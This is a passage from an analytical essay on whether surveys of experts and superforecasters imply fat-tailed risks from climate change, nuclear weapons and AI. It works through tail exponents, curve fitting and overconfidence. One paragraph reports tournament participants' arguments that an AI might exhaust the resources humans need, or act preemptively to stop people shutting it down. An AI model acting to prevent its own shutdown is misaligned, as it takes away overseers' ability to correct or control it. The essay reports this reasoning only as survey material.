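He also tried a generalised Pareto curve, which has a power-law tail, but dropped it because its R² was only 0.19. This is not good evidence against a power law, because the fitted exponent was 38, which makes the tail practically thin. A curve of the same form with an exponent of 1.5 would stay within about one percentage point of the lognormal at all five loss levels, so it should fit about as well. The poor fit seems to come from the fitting procedure rather than the experts' answers.

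The choice of curve raised the social cost of carbon by at most 41 per cent, a modest amount given how much the tails differ, because the calculation uses expected GDP, and losing 95 per cent of GDP is less than twice as bad as losing 50 per cent. The choice would matter far more under Weitzman's valuation. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 1.6 times its value without climate damage if the gamma curve is right, and infinitely more if either of the others is.

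Pindyck also fitted the curves to each respondent's answers separately, which is closer to what the test requires. Nearly every R² was above 0.9, but a curve with two parameters can easily fit six points that well, and he supplied one of the points himself by assuming that the loss could not be negative. The average social cost of carbon was $272 with the gamma curve and $303 with the Fréchet. The difference between groups of respondents was larger. With the best-fitting curve for each person, economists averaged $174 and climate scientists $316. In the group fits, keeping only respondents with at least moderate confidence in their probabilities cut the estimates by about half, mainly because these people gave lower probabilities to extreme losses.

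Even with five loss levels and hundreds of experts, the survey did not establish which kind of tail the experts' forecasts had. It might have done better with a few questions about losses above 50 per cent, where the curves differ most.

### Killing a tenth of humanity and killing everyone

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cruder version of the test for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants gave separate probabilities for AI killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years and for AI causing extinction, which the organisers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. They also answered the same two questions about nuclear weapons.

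Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the medians for AI, and the institute published those for nuclear weapons in a separate post. The death of all of humanity is ten times as many deaths as the death of a tenth, so if deaths followed a power law, the exponent would be the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two outcomes.

| Danger and group | Over 10% die, by 2100 | Extinction, by 2100 | Ratio | Implied tail exponent |
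| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| AI, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 4 | 0.60 |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear, domain experts | 8% | 0.55% | 15 | 1.2 |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. The AI experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters', but the groups were closer on the ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk, which was 4 for the experts and 5.6 for the superforecasters. A tail exponent below 1 would mean that the very worst events account for most of the expected deaths.

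Two points fit an exponential as exactly as they fit a power law, so these exponents are not measurements of a tail. They also depend on how one measures harm. On Pindyck's logarithmic scale, killing all but 5,000 of 8 billion people is about 136 times as bad as killing a tenth of them, compared with about ten times by death count. On that scale, the same AI medians give exponents of 0.35 and 0.28.

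The ratio of two medians can also misrepresent individual experts' forecasts. Suppose three experts put the chances of catastrophe and extinction at 4 and 3 per cent, 12 and 0.5 per cent, and 20 and 10 per cent. The medians are 12 and 3 per cent, a ratio of 4, but the experts' own ratios are 1.3, 24 and 2. Medians are a sensible way to forecast each question. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that using them improved short-run accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But medians discard the link between each person's answers, which a test of the tail needs.

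The ratios also change with the time horizon. For AI, the superforecasters' medians imply an exponent of 2.0 by 2030, 1.4 by 2050 and 0.75 by 2100. If the severity of each event followed one fixed power law, the ratio would be nearly the same for every period. The change may occur because forecasters expect later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone. However, the exponents for nuclear weapons also fall, from 2.7 to 2.3 to 1.7. The superforecasters who answered a question about nuclear arsenals expected only a small increase, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Some of the change may therefore come from how people handle very small probabilities.

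A public survey alongside the tournament supports that suspicion. Its medians by 2100 were 10 per cent for nuclear catastrophe and 2 per cent for nuclear extinction, a ratio of only 5. Its median for extinction by 2030 was 1 per cent, a thousand times the superforecasters'. Many people may regard 1 per cent as a very small number, so a low ratio can reflect a reluctance to write 0.001 per cent rather than a considered belief about the worst outcomes.

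Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Among the fifth of participants who were best at this, the median forecasts imply AI exponents of 1.3 for superforecasters and 1.1 for domain experts, compared with 0.75 and 0.60 for the full groups. These subgroups had only 16 and five members, and as Hadshar points out, people who are good at predicting other people's answers may not be good at long-range forecasting.

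### A continuous tail or distinct outcomes

A further problem is that deaths cannot exceed about 8 billion. A power law that stops there gives almost no probability to an event that kills all but 5,000 people, because that death toll is within a millionth of the limit. The exponents above come from counting as extinction all the probability that an unlimited power law would put beyond 8 billion deaths. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of a few per cent is therefore treating it as a distinct outcome, whether or not she thinks lesser harms follow a power law.

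The tournament's written arguments fit this reading. Some participants doubted that AI could cause extinction because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others thought an AI might use up the resources people need to survive, or act first to stop people shutting it down. Both groups argued about which mechanism would operate, rather than treating extinction as a larger draw from the same distribution that produces smaller disasters.

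The forecasts for nuclear weapons depended a good deal on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if burning cities filled the sky with soot. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of two about catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven about extinction. It suggests that they may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. If so, the gap between their exponents of 1.2 and 1.7 mostly reflects their disagreement about nuclear winter.

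A third level of harm shows that the two-point exponent is unreliable. Superforecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. Their median was 4 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for a catastrophe and 0.001 per cent for extinction. These figures imply an exponent of 0.15 between 1,000 and 800 million deaths and 2.7 between 800 million deaths and extinction, so no single power law fits all three. The comparison is loose, since only 37 superforecasters answered the question about 1,000 deaths and 88 answered the others, but it suggests that they expected physical limits to make very large nuclear disasters less likely.

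For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave an informal questionnaire to participants at a conference in Oxford. The participants made their best guesses about disasters before 2100, including three levels of harm from AI.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
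| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The nuclear probabilities fall steeply between a billion deaths and extinction, but the AI probabilities don't fall at all. The AI figures resemble the estimates of the third forecaster in the opening example, who thinks that an AI able to kill a great many people would kill everyone. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that people see distinct outcomes, but it is weak evidence. The medians may come from different people, and the question covered only superintelligent AI, which leaves out disasters involving weaker systems. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution.

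### Long tails in arrival dates

Surveys about when AI will reach a given level of ability ask for more points on each person's probability distribution than surveys about harm do. AI Impacts asks researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think there is a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that this will have happened, and the other half give probabilities for three fixed dates.

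For its first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the project fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* did the same with 1,714 answers from 2023 and reported a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

A gamma curve has a thin tail whatever the respondent says. Its density is proportional to t^(r−1) × e^(−λt), where t is the waiting time and r and λ are the two fitted parameters. When t is large enough, the exponential factor dominates. Averaging the curves still gives a thin tail, as averaging two normal curves did in the commuter example.

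A respondent might give a 50 per cent chance that an event happens within 20 years and a 90 per cent chance that it happens within 50. A gamma curve through these two points gives about a 1 in 120,000 chance that it takes more than 200 years. A log-logistic curve through the same points, which has a power-law tail, gives 1 in 250. The respondent gave no estimate for 200 years, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

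In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the gamma curve often misses even the points that respondents gave. It has two parameters, so it can't always pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. These errors come from the least-squares method, which Pindyck also used and which tends to fit two points well and the one at 10 or 90 per cent poorly. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15 per cent of the answers.

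He then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the average forecast hardly changed. This supports the estimate of the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, but not estimates of the far tail, because the curves' shape beyond the last point is also an assumption.

When researchers were asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every occupation, the median raw answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few very large answers account for nearly all of that mean, so it reflects disagreement among researchers rather than the tail of any one person's forecast.

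Even the median forecast depends on the format of the question. For the question about tasks, researchers who had to name the year when the probability would reach 50 per cent gave a median answer of 20 years away. Among those who had to give probabilities for fixed dates, the median answer didn't reach 50 per cent until 40 years. Since the format can double the median wait, these surveys can't establish the shape of the tail, which is harder to measure.

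A long tail in arrival dates would mean that advanced AI, and any harm it might do, could be centuries away. It would not imply a long tail in the severity of that harm, because uncertainty about the date doesn't determine uncertainty about the harm. Someone could be quite unsure when advanced AI will arrive but sure that it will be harmless.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel also focuses mostly on capabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others about AI's progress, adoption and effects. In 2026 the institute asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with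 1.5 hours when the survey began.

A forecast of a time horizon could have a fat tail, because a time horizon has no upper limit. Whether it does can't be judged from three similar medians. The panel's 99th percentiles would be more useful, though they would still be forecasts of capability, not harm.

### Intervals that are too narrow

People who state a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow. In many experiments, the truth has fallen outside people's 90 per cent intervals far more often than one time in ten. If AI forecasters also make their ranges too narrow, the risk of extreme outcomes is larger than their answers imply.

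Suppose an expert's forecast is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, but her 90 per cent intervals contain the truth only half the time. If the right curve is also normal with the same centre, its standard deviation is 2.4. The probability of a value more than 5 above the centre then rises from 1 in 3.5 million to 2 per cent.

This correction widens the spread, but the tail stays thin. The tail would become fat if nobody knew how overconfident she was and the correction factor had no upper limit. That is Weitzman's mechanism, with her overconfidence as the unknown scale. Overconfidence is therefore a good reason to give extreme outcomes more probability than experts do, but it doesn't by itself justify a power law.

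Although stated quantiles may make a tail look too thin, stated probabilities of rare disasters may make it look too fat. Pindyck points out that random errors in experts' answers will tend to push small probabilities up, because probabilities can't go below zero. Suppose the superforecasters' considered view of AI extinction was 0.1 per cent, and such errors raised their median to 0.38 per cent. Their considered view would imply an exponent of 1.3 instead of 0.75. It isn't obvious whether the error in quantiles or the error in probabilities is larger for AI.

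Forecasts that can already be checked don't settle whether experts' forecasts of open-ended harm have fat tails. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The median forecast was too low, but whether the experts' intervals were too narrow depends on how many experts allowed for such a score.

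The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Institute's other review of the tournament found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer the experts' ratio of 4 to the superforecasters' 5.6.

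Testing a tail would also take many more questions. If forecasters stated a 99th percentile for each of 38 independent quantities and were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 68 per cent chance that no outcome exceeded it. If their 99th percentiles were really 95th percentiles, there would still be a 14 per cent chance that none did. Seeing no such outcome in 38 questions would therefore be only weak evidence that the forecasters' tails were thick enough, and no evidence about outcomes beyond the 99th percentile.

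None of these AI surveys distinguishes a fat tail from a wide spread. The institute could get closer by using the tournament's existing answers to calculate the ratio between each forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, which would at least remove the problem with medians. Telling a power law from a thin tail would require new questions, asking each forecaster for the probabilities that AI kills more than 1,000, 100,000, 10 million and a billion people over the same period. Extinction would need a separate question, since a forecaster may think it has little to do with how smaller disasters are distributed.
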